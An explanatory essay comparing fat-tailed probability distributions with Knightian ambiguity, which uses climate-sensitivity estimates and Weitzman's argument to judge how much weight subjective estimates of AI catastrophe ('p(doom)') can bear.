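# Is uncertainty about AI catastrophe a fat-tailed distribution or unquantifiable ambiguity?

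## Fat tails, ambiguity and the question about AI

Fat tails and ambiguity are two ideas that economists use to reason about rare disasters. A probability distribution has a fat tail when very large outcomes are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Someone faces ambiguity when they can list the possible outcomes but have no good grounds for choosing one set of probabilities. Climate economists have used fat tails to argue for strong action against global warming. Some AI researchers and executives now put percentages on the chance that AI kills everyone, and their critics doubt that these percentages can support a similar argument, or any argument at all.

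### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome or, for a continuous quantity such as temperature, to every range of outcomes. The probabilities add up to 1. The mean is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a lottery ticket that pays $1,000 with a probability of 1 in 500, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of $2. The tail is the part of the distribution that covers extreme outcomes, far from the centre. For disasters, the upper tail matters. It is usually drawn as an exceedance curve, which shows, for each size of harm, the probability of harm at least that large.

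Tails differ in how fast this curve falls. The normal distribution, the bell curve that fits human heights fairly well, has a thin tail, which means that extreme outcomes quickly become very rare as distance from the mean grows. Statisticians measure that distance in standard deviations. An outcome at least two standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 2.3%, or 1 in 44. At four standard deviations, the probability is about 1 in 32,000, some 700 times lower. At eight, it is about 50 billion times lower than at four.

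A fat tail follows, at least roughly, a power law: P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(-a), where P(X > x) is the probability that the quantity X exceeds x, and c is a constant. The number a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 2, doubling x multiplies the probability by 2^(-2), which is one quarter. An outcome twice as extreme is four times rarer, and it stays four times rarer however far out one starts. The two curves soon part company even if they begin at the same point:

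| Size of outcome | Normal distribution | Power law, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size (two standard deviations) | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| Twice that | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 176 |
| Four times that | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 703 |

The exponent also determines how much extreme outcomes contribute to the mean. Suppose that X is never below 1 and that P(X > x) equals x^(-a). If a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1), and outcomes above a threshold t contribute a share t^(1 − a) of it. With an exponent of 2, the mean is 2, and outcomes above 100 have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and contribute 1% of the mean. With an exponent of 1.1, the mean is 11, and outcomes above 100 have a probability of about 1 in 160 and contribute 63% of the mean. With an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, because the sum grows without limit as larger outcomes are included.

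A cap on the quantity makes the mean finite again. Deaths in a disaster, for instance, cannot exceed the number of people alive. But when the exponent is low, the mean depends heavily on the cap. With an exponent of 1, and with every outcome above the cap counted as equal to the cap, raising the cap from a thousand to a million raises the mean from about 7.9 to about 14.8.

These sums matter to anyone who compares policies by expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by probability. They can usually neglect the most extreme scenarios if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, most of the case for acting may come from such scenarios, even though they will probably never happen.

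### Risk, uncertainty and two urns

All of this arithmetic starts from a distribution that somebody has written down. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight recognised two ways to get one: calculation from first principles, as with dice, and statistics of past experience, as in insurance. He reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but can pool thousands of houses and know fairly well how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for the remaining cases, in which the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of instances to count.

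People who cite Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty tend to leave out a concession he made. He held that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts when a decision stands entirely alone. The person turns an opinion into odds, so many successes in so many trials, and feels toward those odds as toward any others. Knight thought sensible people hardly ever see a decision that way, except when it stakes their whole fortune or life. Human extinction would be the purest case of that exception. On Knight's own account, then, his distinction loses its practical force for the decisions to which people now most want to apply it.

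In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. About such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People still have to act, and Keynes listed three ways they do so while looking rational, all of which he expected to fail under strain. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, they assume that current prices and opinion already reflect what is coming, and, knowing their own judgment to be worthless, they copy the average judgment of everyone else.

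Knight's concession is partly a claim about behaviour, and one can check it by offering people a single bet. Daniel Ellsberg did so while working at the RAND Corporation. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between two urns of 100 balls each. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds only red and black balls, but in an undisclosed proportion. A person picks an urn, draws one ball at random and wins $100 if it has the winning colour.

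Most people would rather draw from the known urn when red wins, and most would also prefer it when black wins. Each choice looks sensible by itself, and many people make both.

No single probability can explain these preferences. If p is the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, then the probability of black is 1 − p, because there are only two colours. Preferring the known urn when red wins means that p is less than 0.5. Preferring it when black wins means that 1 − p is less than 0.5, so p is greater than 0.5, a contradiction. Someone with p = 0.5 would not care which urn they used, and someone with any other p would prefer the unknown urn for one of the two colours. Dislike of risk cannot explain the preferences either, because every bet has the same two payoffs, $100 and nothing.

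The result was a problem for the leading theory of the day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage had proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency axioms acts as if they hold a single subjective probability for each event and maximise expected utility. A subjective probability is a number that expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not frequencies or a model support it. Ellsberg concluded that no one can infer meaningful probabilities, even approximately, from choices like those over the urns. He also put such choices to some of the best decision theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson chose as the axioms require. Others, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking them over, so carelessness alone does not explain the violations.

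A set of probabilities does fit the common preference. Suppose the person regards any p between 0.4 and 0.6 as admissible and values each bet at the least favourable p in that range. Either bet on the unknown urn is then worth $40 on average, and either bet on the known urn is worth $50. The range can be narrow or wide, so ambiguity comes in degrees. Someone who can only place p between 0 and 1 is much worse off than someone who can place it between 0.49 and 0.51.

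The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) applies the idea to regulation in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. Officials may know that a course of action could lead to several bad outcomes but know little or nothing about the probability of each. Sunstein says this may be true of AI.

Even that description assumes that the list from A to E is complete. If it isn't, the problem is unawareness, which is deeper than ambiguity because we don't even know the possible outcomes. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, we at least know that the ball will be red or black. Knight mentioned unawareness in an afterthought about events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) retells a business example from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden. A large maker of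 mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not seriously considered that the computing might happen in laptops and game consoles. Wider error bars would not have helped, because the forecast covered only the amount of computing and not the kind of machine that would do it.

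### Two arguments for caution

A fat tail is a property of a particular probability distribution. Ambiguity means that no single distribution is justified well enough to be chosen over the others. Either can occur without the other. The St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, has a very fat tail but no ambiguity. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss and doubles with every further toss. Every probability is known exactly, and the chance of winning at least x dollars, for each possible prize x, is 2/x. This is a power law with an exponent of 1 and an infinite mean. Ellsberg's unknown urn is ambiguous but has no fat tail, since nobody can win more than $100.

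People confuse fat tails with ambiguity partly because a prior can turn ambiguity into a distribution. A prior is the probability distribution a person holds before considering the evidence under study. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible mixture in the unknown urn gets a 50% chance of red, and the ambiguity no longer appears in the calculation. Averaging several rival models of a physical system in the same way also produces a single distribution. Its tail is often fatter than those of most of the individual models, but it is only as trustworthy as the weights given to the models.

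The distinction matters because fat tails and ambiguity support caution in different ways. Someone arguing from a fat tail multiplies losses by their probabilities and finds that the extreme cases dominate the total. An opponent will dispute the exponent, the cap or the size of the losses. Someone arguing from ambiguity compares how policies fare across a range of probability distributions instead of relying on one. This requires a rule for how much weight to give the bad distributions, and economists and philosophers have proposed several. An opponent will ask why the range has those limits, or why the worst case should count for so much. Anyone who claims both that the expected loss is enormous and that nobody can know the probabilities has to explain which probabilities they used to calculate that loss.

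### A climate quantity and an AI probability

Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause. It is a physical quantity with a definite value that nobody knows precisely, and scientists estimate it from models and data. Economists who speak of the fat tail of climate change usually mean the chance that this value is very high.

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an AI-caused event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. P(doom) is a popular term for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. No such event has occurred, and the probability estimates in circulation come mostly from the judgment of experts and forecasters.

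One of those figures set off a public quarrel in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had accused both it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human goals, publicly agreed that the danger was real. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's September 9 post, which put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems able to improve themselves, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for them.

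Hubinger's estimate changed as others repeated it. Maxwell's headline dropped the "more than". Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moved the deadline to 2030, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and it was Coxon who had written about the end of the decade. "More than 10%" is also only a lower bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 95%. In the terms of Ellsberg's urns, Hubinger had given a wide range of probabilities.

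Critics of p(doom) mostly attacked its basis. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that both are missing, because nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could at least study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepted that probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but objected to broadcasting them to a public that will take them for measurements. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and long records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash. She also pointed to the spread of estimates among prominent people, from 10–25% for Anthropic's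 chief executive, Dario Amodei, to more than 95% for the author Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Both critics are in effect applying Knight's test, and by that test they are right that this is not measurable risk, because there is no group of instances. The number can still have meaning, since a subjective probability needs no frequencies behind it, and Knight himself remarked how readily people act on a hunch. But the criticism shows that 10% for extinction by AI and 10% for rain rest on very different support, much as 50% for the unknown urn differs from 50% for the known one. It is harder to say whether this difference should change what anybody does.

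The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a good example of the difficulty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how much to worry about AI, and he calls himself far too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk. In the same post he reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point and the population is more than eight billion. It does not require an estimate of the total risk, but it does require an estimate of how much mathematicians would reduce that risk, and nobody has measured either quantity.

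Harford makes the same point about everyone who quotes a p(doom). He cites Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford asks what a sensible estimate would even look like. He takes his standard from Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert forecasts. Under that standard, a prediction needs an objective measure and a deadline, and then we wait to see whether it comes true. Waiting is a poor test of a prediction that all humans will die, because nobody would be left to check the result if it were right.

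Harford sees some promise in a newer project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms of several sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. This approach is attractive because people can observe the smaller losses, which might hold some information about the larger ones. Together, the forecasts form a rough exceedance curve. Data can support the part of the curve that covers smaller losses, but extending it to the largest ones requires an assumption about its shape where there are no data, as economists had to make for climate sensitivity.

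## How climate sensitivity got its heavy upper tail

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else in the climate changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, in ways that are harder to predict. These responses, called feedbacks, on balance amplify the warming. The upper tail of climate sensitivity comes largely from the arithmetic of that amplification.

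### Why the upper side stretches

The feedback factor, f, is the extra warming that each degree of warming causes through these responses. If f is 0.65, the original 1.2°C brings another 0.78°C, which brings another 0.51°C, and so on in ever smaller rounds. The series 1 + f + f² + … adds up to 1/(1 − f), so climate sensitivity is

S = S0/(1 − f),

where S0 is the 1.2°C without feedbacks. An f of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. If f reached 1, every round would be as large as the one before and the warming would never settle.

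Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, worked out what uncertainty about f does to S. They illustrated it with a bell curve for f with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of studies that measure the feedbacks inside large climate models. In one set of models they used, water vapour and related temperature changes in the atmosphere contributed 0.42 to f, clouds 0.17, and snow and ice 0.11. Clouds contributed most of the uncertainty. Moving along the bell curve in equal steps gives these sensitivities:

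| Feedback factor f | Distance from the mean | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | two standard deviations below | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | one below | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | none | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | one above | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | two above | 13.3°C |

Every step in f is 0.13, but the steps in S grow from about half a degree to almost eight. An error of a given size in f therefore changes S much more when f is high, so symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks becomes uncertainty about warming that is skewed toward high values.

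Each further degree of S corresponds to a narrower range of f, and this sets how quickly the upper tail thins out. Sensitivities from 3 to 4°C correspond to values of f from 0.60 to 0.70, while those from 10 to 11°C correspond to values from 0.880 to 0.891. In general, the range for one degree is about S0/S² wide, so it shrinks to a quarter each time S doubles. Very high sensitivities all come from values of f just below 1, and the bell curve is nearly flat over such a short range. The probability density of S therefore falls roughly as 1/S² far out, and the probability of exceeding a given S falls roughly as 1/S, which is a tail exponent of 1. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, give the tail index as 2 because they count the power in the density, and they conclude that the variance is infinite. With a density of 1/S²,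 the mean is infinite too, as in the St Petersburg game.

"Far out" here means beyond about 50°C, though. Doubling S comes close to halving the probability only above that point, and nobody thinks that a formula with a constant f describes the Earth at such temperatures. With Roe and Baker's numbers, leaving out values of f at or above 1, which they regard as unphysical, the probability that S exceeds 10°C is about 3.5% and the probability that it exceeds 20°C is about 0.9%. That is nearly a fourfold drop, whereas a pure power law with an exponent of 1 would give a halving. The probability in the tail also depends heavily on the constant c in front of the power law. If scientists halved the standard deviation of f, the exponent would still be 1, but c would shrink more than 20,000-fold. The distribution is certainly skewed between 4.5 and 10°C, where most of the argument takes place, but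 we can learn little from its exponent about how much probability lies there.

Roe and Baker thought the skew would be hard to remove. Under their formula, the probability of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18–20% whether the standard deviation of f is 0.10 or 0.20. They did not expect a very different range in the next report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

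Alexis Hannart and two colleagues objected in 2009 that a bell curve for f allows impossible values at or above 1, and they called the analysis a mathematical artefact with no connection to climate. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, answered with a calculation that needs no bell curve for feedbacks. It divides the warming observed so far (about 0.76°C) by the net heating responsible for it (about 0.90 watts per square metre, after subtracting the heat that the oceans are still absorbing). Multiplying by the 3.7 watts that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds gives a sensitivity of 3.1°C. But the net heating is uncertain by 0.55 watts either way, mainly because particle pollution reflects sunlight and offsets an unknown share of the greenhouse heating. The sensitivity would be 1.9°C if the net heating were 1.45 watts, and 8.0°C if it were 0.35 watts. The 5–95%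 range is 1.5 to 12.1°C, wider than the feedback model's 2.1 to 8.6°C.

The same heavy tail appears whenever someone divides by an uncertain number that may be close to zero. The two methods' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Roe and Armour also show that both rearrange the same energy budget. They expected further progress on the tail to come from combining several estimates, or from comparing models with observations region by region.

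### Combining three kinds of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined three kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They estimated the warming that the feedbacks active over about 150 years would eventually produce, which is closely related to long-run climate sensitivity.

In process studies, researchers examine the feedbacks one at a time. They observe how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to temperature today, simulate some of these processes in fine detail, and add the results together. With the instrumental record, they compare the warming since the nineteenth century with the change in heating over the same period, much as in Roe and Armour's division. Past climates involved much larger changes. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, carbon dioxide was lower and ice sheets covered much of North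 America, and geological traces show roughly how cold the world was. Researchers can also study periods warmer than today.

Each source of evidence has a different weakness. The instrumental record is the best evidence against very low sensitivity, because the planet has already warmed too much for that. It is weak evidence against high sensitivity, because reflective particles may have masked much of the heating. Cold past climates are better evidence against high sensitivity than against low. If sensitivity were well above 4.5°C, the last ice age should have been colder than the surviving evidence suggests.

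Sherwood and colleagues combined the lines of evidence by estimating how likely each would be under every possible sensitivity, then multiplying those likelihoods. A value remains plausible only if no line of evidence counts strongly against it. If one line showed that sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0 and 4°C, together they would place it between 3 and 4°C. They found a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7°C. Without the evidence from past climates, the top of the 90% range would be 6.4°C.

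Multiplying the lines of evidence is legitimate only if they don't share errors. Sherwood and colleagues explain this with thermometers. Combining readings from two thermometers of different design, each with a typical error of 2°C, reduces the error to about 1.4°C. Reading one thermometer twice doesn't reduce it, because both readings have the same error. The team found one important error that the process studies and the instrumental record might share. The geographical pattern of warming affects clouds, so a mistake about the pattern that carbon dioxide produces would distort the estimates from both. In a simplified calculation with only those two lines, allowing for the shared error widened the 90% range from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. A known dependence therefore has a limited effect, but unknown ones are harder to rule out because all three lines use climate models somewhere in their interpretation.

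### Half a century of ranges

The first calculation of climate sensitivity, by the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius in 1896, gave 5–6°C. In 1979, a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney proposed the modern range of 1.5–4.5°C, without attaching a probability to it. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) traces the range's later history. The IPCC adopted it in 1990 and kept it in its next two reports. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, but left the upper end at 4.5°C. The IPCC came to call this range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, so up to a third of the probability could lie outside it.

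A range like this gives very little information about the upper tail. Wagner and Zeckhauser needed a complete curve, so they followed earlier work and assumed a 78% probability inside the range, halfway between the IPCC's thresholds for "likely" (66%) and "very likely" (90%). They split the remainder evenly, which left 11% above 4.5°C. They then fitted a log-normal distribution, whose upper tail is heavier than an exponential one but thinner than a power law. These choices are reasonable, but the IPCC had specified neither the 11% nor the shape of the curve.

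The range narrowed in 2020 and 2021. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) attributes the narrowing largely to Sherwood and colleagues. That article responds to a working group, commissioned by the US Department of Energy, that had criticised their estimate. Roe and Baker correctly predicted that the IPCC would not narrow its range in its next report, but it did in the following one, mostly because scientists combined several kinds of evidence.

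Evidence from past climates then seemed to extend the upper tail again. In the Pliocene, a warm epoch that ended about 2.6 million years ago, the air for a time held about as much carbon dioxide as it does today. Scientists had thought the world was about 3°C warmer then than before industrialisation, but newer reconstructions put the figure near 4°C, which suggests a sensitivity of 4.8°C. The newsletter essay *Climate Sensitivity* notes that James Hansen and colleagues had reached the same estimate in 2023, mainly from the transition between ice ages and warm periods, with an uncertainty of 1.2°C either way.

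In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) traced especially strong Pliocene warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic to smaller ice sheets and to different vegetation and land surfaces. When they fed the Pliocene warming pattern into five atmospheric models, low clouds thinned over those oceans and let in more sunlight. All five models were more sensitive to this pattern than to the one expected from carbon dioxide alone. Part of the Pliocene's warmth therefore came from conditions that a doubling of carbon dioxide would not reproduce. After this correction and a similar one for the Last Glacial Maximum, the median estimate of climate sensitivity fell to 2.8°C and the top of the 90% range to 4.0°C.

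| Estimate | Centre | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney's committee, 1979 | – | 1.5–4.5°C, no probability stated | – |
| IPCC, 2007 | 3°C | 2–4.5°C | – |
| IPCC, 2013 | none given | 1.5–4.5°C | – |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.4–3.4°C | 2.1–4.0°C |

The estimate in the newest row may be revised. The size of the correction is uncertain because records from the Southern Ocean are sparse, and Cooper and colleagues warn that losing the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could set off similar amplifying feedbacks. Other recent evidence suggests higher sensitivity. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a new way of grading climate models, in which the models that scientists had set aside for running too hot turn out to be the accurate ones. On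 that view, existing policies lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. Still, the upper limits in the table have come down because scientists learned more about clouds, ice ages and ocean temperatures.

### What the prior contributes

Evidence alone never produces a probability distribution. Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes's rule, which also requires a prior, the probability given to each possible value before considering the evidence. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, a measure of how well each value accounts for the evidence. Very strong evidence makes the prior irrelevant, as in most laboratory measurements, but Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on climate sensitivity is not that strong.

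Many earlier studies used a uniform prior on S, which treats every value between zero and some upper bound as equally likely. David Frame and colleagues defended this in 2005 as a way of representing ignorance, but it makes high values likely before any evidence is considered. With a bound of 20°C, a uniform prior puts 70% of the probability above 6°C. In terms of the feedback factor f, half of the probability lies between 0.88 and 0.94.

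The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves attacked the practice in a paper of their own. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, gives their main finding: the results depend strongly on the upper bound that the researcher happens to choose. A small calculation shows how. Take Roe and Baker's bell curve for f as the only evidence, and combine it with three different priors:

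| Prior | Probability that S exceeds 6°C |
|---|---|
| Uniform in f, below 1 | 12% |
| Uniform in S, from 0 to 10°C | 30% |
| Uniform in S, from 0 to 20°C | 46% |

Every row uses the same evidence. If the bound rises further, the probability climbs towards 100%. This is because evidence that cannot exclude an f of 1 fits a sensitivity of 50°C and one of 500°C almost equally well, and the uniform prior includes more such values as the bound rises. Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) reports a similar effect in the study by Frame and colleagues, where the same data give very different 95% bounds depending on whether the prior is uniform in sensitivity or in feedback.

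Annan and Hargreaves replaced the uniform prior with priors meant to represent reasonable expert opinion. One was a Cauchy distribution, whose own density falls as 1/S² for large S. They concluded that the 95% upper limit lay close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C. Skeptical Science quotes them as saying that the long fat tail of earlier estimates "simply disappears". A good part of the tail that economists had been reading about therefore came from the prior.

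Their remedy may count some evidence twice, because experts form their opinions partly from the same temperature records that the calculation then uses. Sherwood and colleagues point out that neither expert judgments nor climate models are fully independent of those records. Their own main calculation uses a uniform prior on each feedback. Before any evidence comes in, this prior already makes high values of S less likely than low ones, with a density that falls roughly as 1/S². They still prefer it because a uniform prior on S would require the feedbacks to offset one another, so that learning about ice would also teach us something about clouds, and they know of no evidence for such a link.

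The climatologist Judith Curry drew a more radical conclusion from the same dispute. She agreed that the uniform prior fails but doubted that expert opinion could do better, because no prior can represent real ignorance. She relied partly on David Stainforth and colleagues, who had studied large collections of climate-model runs. They argued that the share of runs with a given result reflects the models, and that nobody had connected it to the real-world probability of that result. Curry suggested using methods that set upper and lower limits on a probability, or that only sort outcomes into possible and impossible.

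In a 2014 post, Curry applied James Risbey and Milind Kandlikar's 2007 proposal that scientists state an uncertain quantity only as precisely as the evidence allows. Their scheme requires the most evidence for a full probability distribution, and Curry denied that climate sensitivity qualifies for one. Curry wrote that the lower bound is arguably well defined but the upper bound is not, and called a distribution with a fat tail stretching to infinity "mythical". Curry approved of the IPCC's 2013 report because it gave ranges and a few limits, including a probability below 10% for anything above 6°C, but no best estimate. In Ellsberg's terms, Curry regards the upper end of climate sensitivity as ambiguous.

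Part of this criticism has since lost force. Sherwood and colleagues do not treat model runs as random samples, and they avoid relying on climate models for the size of the key feedbacks unless the mechanism can be checked against other evidence. More importantly, combining several lines of evidence makes the result depend much less on the prior. Using only the Pliocene and a prior uniform in S up to 20°C, Cooper and colleagues get a 95% upper limit of 12.9°C in 2026. Adding the other lines of evidence lowers it to 4.6°C under the same prior, and switching to a prior uniform in feedback lowers it to 4.0°C. The same switch made a larger difference in the 2020 assessment, where it lowered the limit from 5.7 to 4.7°C.

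That reply works up to about the 95% limit. Further out, there is less evidence, and the estimates again depend more on assumptions. Sherwood and colleagues advise more caution about their 90% range than about their 66% range, and they found no way to allow for surprises that nobody can describe. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions decline like a power law or like an exponential. Published upper limits can't show which is right, because a high limit may come from a fat tail or from a thin-tailed distribution with a large spread. The data Conte and Kelly examined were consistent with a fat tail but did not establish one. An economist's estimate of the probability that sensitivity exceeds 8 or 10°C therefore still depends in large part on which distribution the economist chooses.

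### From sensitivity to catastrophe

High sensitivity alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Sensitivity is one link, probably the best studied, in the chain that Wagner and Zeckhauser describe from economic activity to emissions, concentrations, temperatures, impacts and finally damages. They classify only a few of the unknowns along this chain as risks in Knight's sense and the vast majority as uncertainties, with some cases of outright unawareness.

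Emissions depend on what people will do. Modellers usually handle them with scenarios, which Curry describes as plausible possibilities with no likelihood assigned in advance. This is ambiguity almost by definition. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that the highest scenario in the new generation of climate modelling reaches 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C in the previous one. The old scenarios had assumed that coal use would grow and that renewable energy would be expensive, and neither happened. The 1.3°C cut is almost twice the 0.7°C fall in the upper limit on sensitivity between 2020 and 2026, and it came from energy markets rather than new findings about feedbacks. The two figures measure different things, but emissions and sensitivity both determine how hot the world could get.

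Climate sensitivity describes where temperatures end up, and Roe and Armour note that getting there may take thousands of years. The highest sensitivities take longest to show their full effect because the deep ocean warms so slowly. A 5% chance of a very high sensitivity therefore doesn't imply a 5% chance of the corresponding warming this century. For an intermediate emissions scenario, Cooper and colleagues project a 90% probability of 1.9–3.2°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, assuming the ice sheets survive until then.

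The evidence for the damage link is much weaker than for the others. Economists use a damage function, a curve that gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. They can estimate the lower part of the curve from the effects of heat on harvests, work and health, but they have to extrapolate the upper part. Suppose that 4°C of warming would cost 5% of output. Then 8°C would cost 20% if losses grow with the square of the warming, and 80% if they grow with its fourth power. At 1.5°C both curves give a loss below 1%, so it is hard to tell from experience so far which is closer to the truth.

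Conte and Kelly observe that there is little or no data on how most economies would perform after a warming of 7°C or more. Citing the economist Robert Pindyck, they conclude that nobody has established whether the resulting distribution of consumption is thin-tailed or fat-tailed. Pindyck has long criticised the damage functions in economic models of climate change as largely the modellers' own assumptions. Wagner and Zeckhauser are more sympathetic to the models, but they too expect any damage curve that includes abrupt changes beyond the historical record to be speculative. To show how uncertain such estimates are, they note that the US government's estimate of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide rose from $25 to $40 between 2010 and 2013. The discount rate and other underlying assumptions stayed the same, and the increase came mainly from updates to the models, including an explicit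 treatment of damage from rising seas.

The question is even harder for a catastrophe than for a percentage of output, since the losses would come through famine, war or the breakdown of states, and there is no historical case of warming causing a global collapse. Suppose that the chance of warming above 5°C is 1% and the chance of warming above 3°C is 40%. If collapse requires 5°C, its probability is 1%. If there is a 5% chance that 3°C would be enough, the probability becomes 0.95 × 1% plus 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%, and two thirds of that comes from a judgment about how fragile societies are. Better measurements of clouds would not improve that judgment. The probability of climate catastrophe is therefore a closer counterpart to p(doom) than the distribution of climate sensitivity is, and it rests on far weaker evidence than the physics does.

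## Weitzman's argument from unknown parameters to a fat tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that if nobody can learn enough to rule out the worst outcomes, ordinary expected-utility theory gives them more weight, and they can come to dominate the whole calculation. Climate change was his example, but the proof contains no climate science. It assumes an uncertain quantity, a limited number of observations and losses with no known upper limit.

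### From a bell curve to a power law

Weitzman compares the present with a date about two centuries ahead. He sets present consumption at 1 and uses C for future consumption after climate damage. He then works with Y, the natural logarithm of C. If Y is 0, people consume as much as they do today. If Y is −1, they consume 37% as much, and each further drop of 1 in Y cuts consumption to 37% of its previous level.

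He assumes that Y follows a bell curve with a known centre but an unknown standard deviation, s. People have to estimate s from n observations, which he loosely compares to the findings of n scientific or economic studies. If they knew s, the tail would be thin, but a finite sample always leaves some uncertainty about it. Suppose the data suggest that s is 1 but leave a 5% chance that it is 2. If s is 1, an outcome at least five units below the centre has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. If s is 2, the same outcome is only two and a half standard deviations below the centre, and its probability is 1 in 161. The overall probability is therefore about 1 in 3,200, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that s is 2.

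Weitzman averages over all possible values of s in the same way, weighting each by a prior and by how well it fits the observations. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) gives the simplest case. If both the mean and the standard deviation are unknown, n observations leave a Student-t with n − 1 "degrees of freedom", and that number is also the tail exponent. Ten observations leave nine:

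| Distance from the centre | Bell curve, s known to be 1 | Student-t, nine degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 in 44 | 1 in 26 |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 units | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 560,000 |

At five units, the Student-t makes the outcome about 1,300 times as likely as the bell curve does. Part of the gap is due to this Student-t's wider overall spread, but a bell curve with the same standard deviation would still give a probability of only 1 in 190,000.

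An exponent of 9 is high, though, so this distribution has a finite mean and variance. Extreme outcomes dominate a mean when the exponent is close to 1. They become a problem here when Weitzman adds an assumption about how much people would mind being poor.

### Why expected marginal utility diverges

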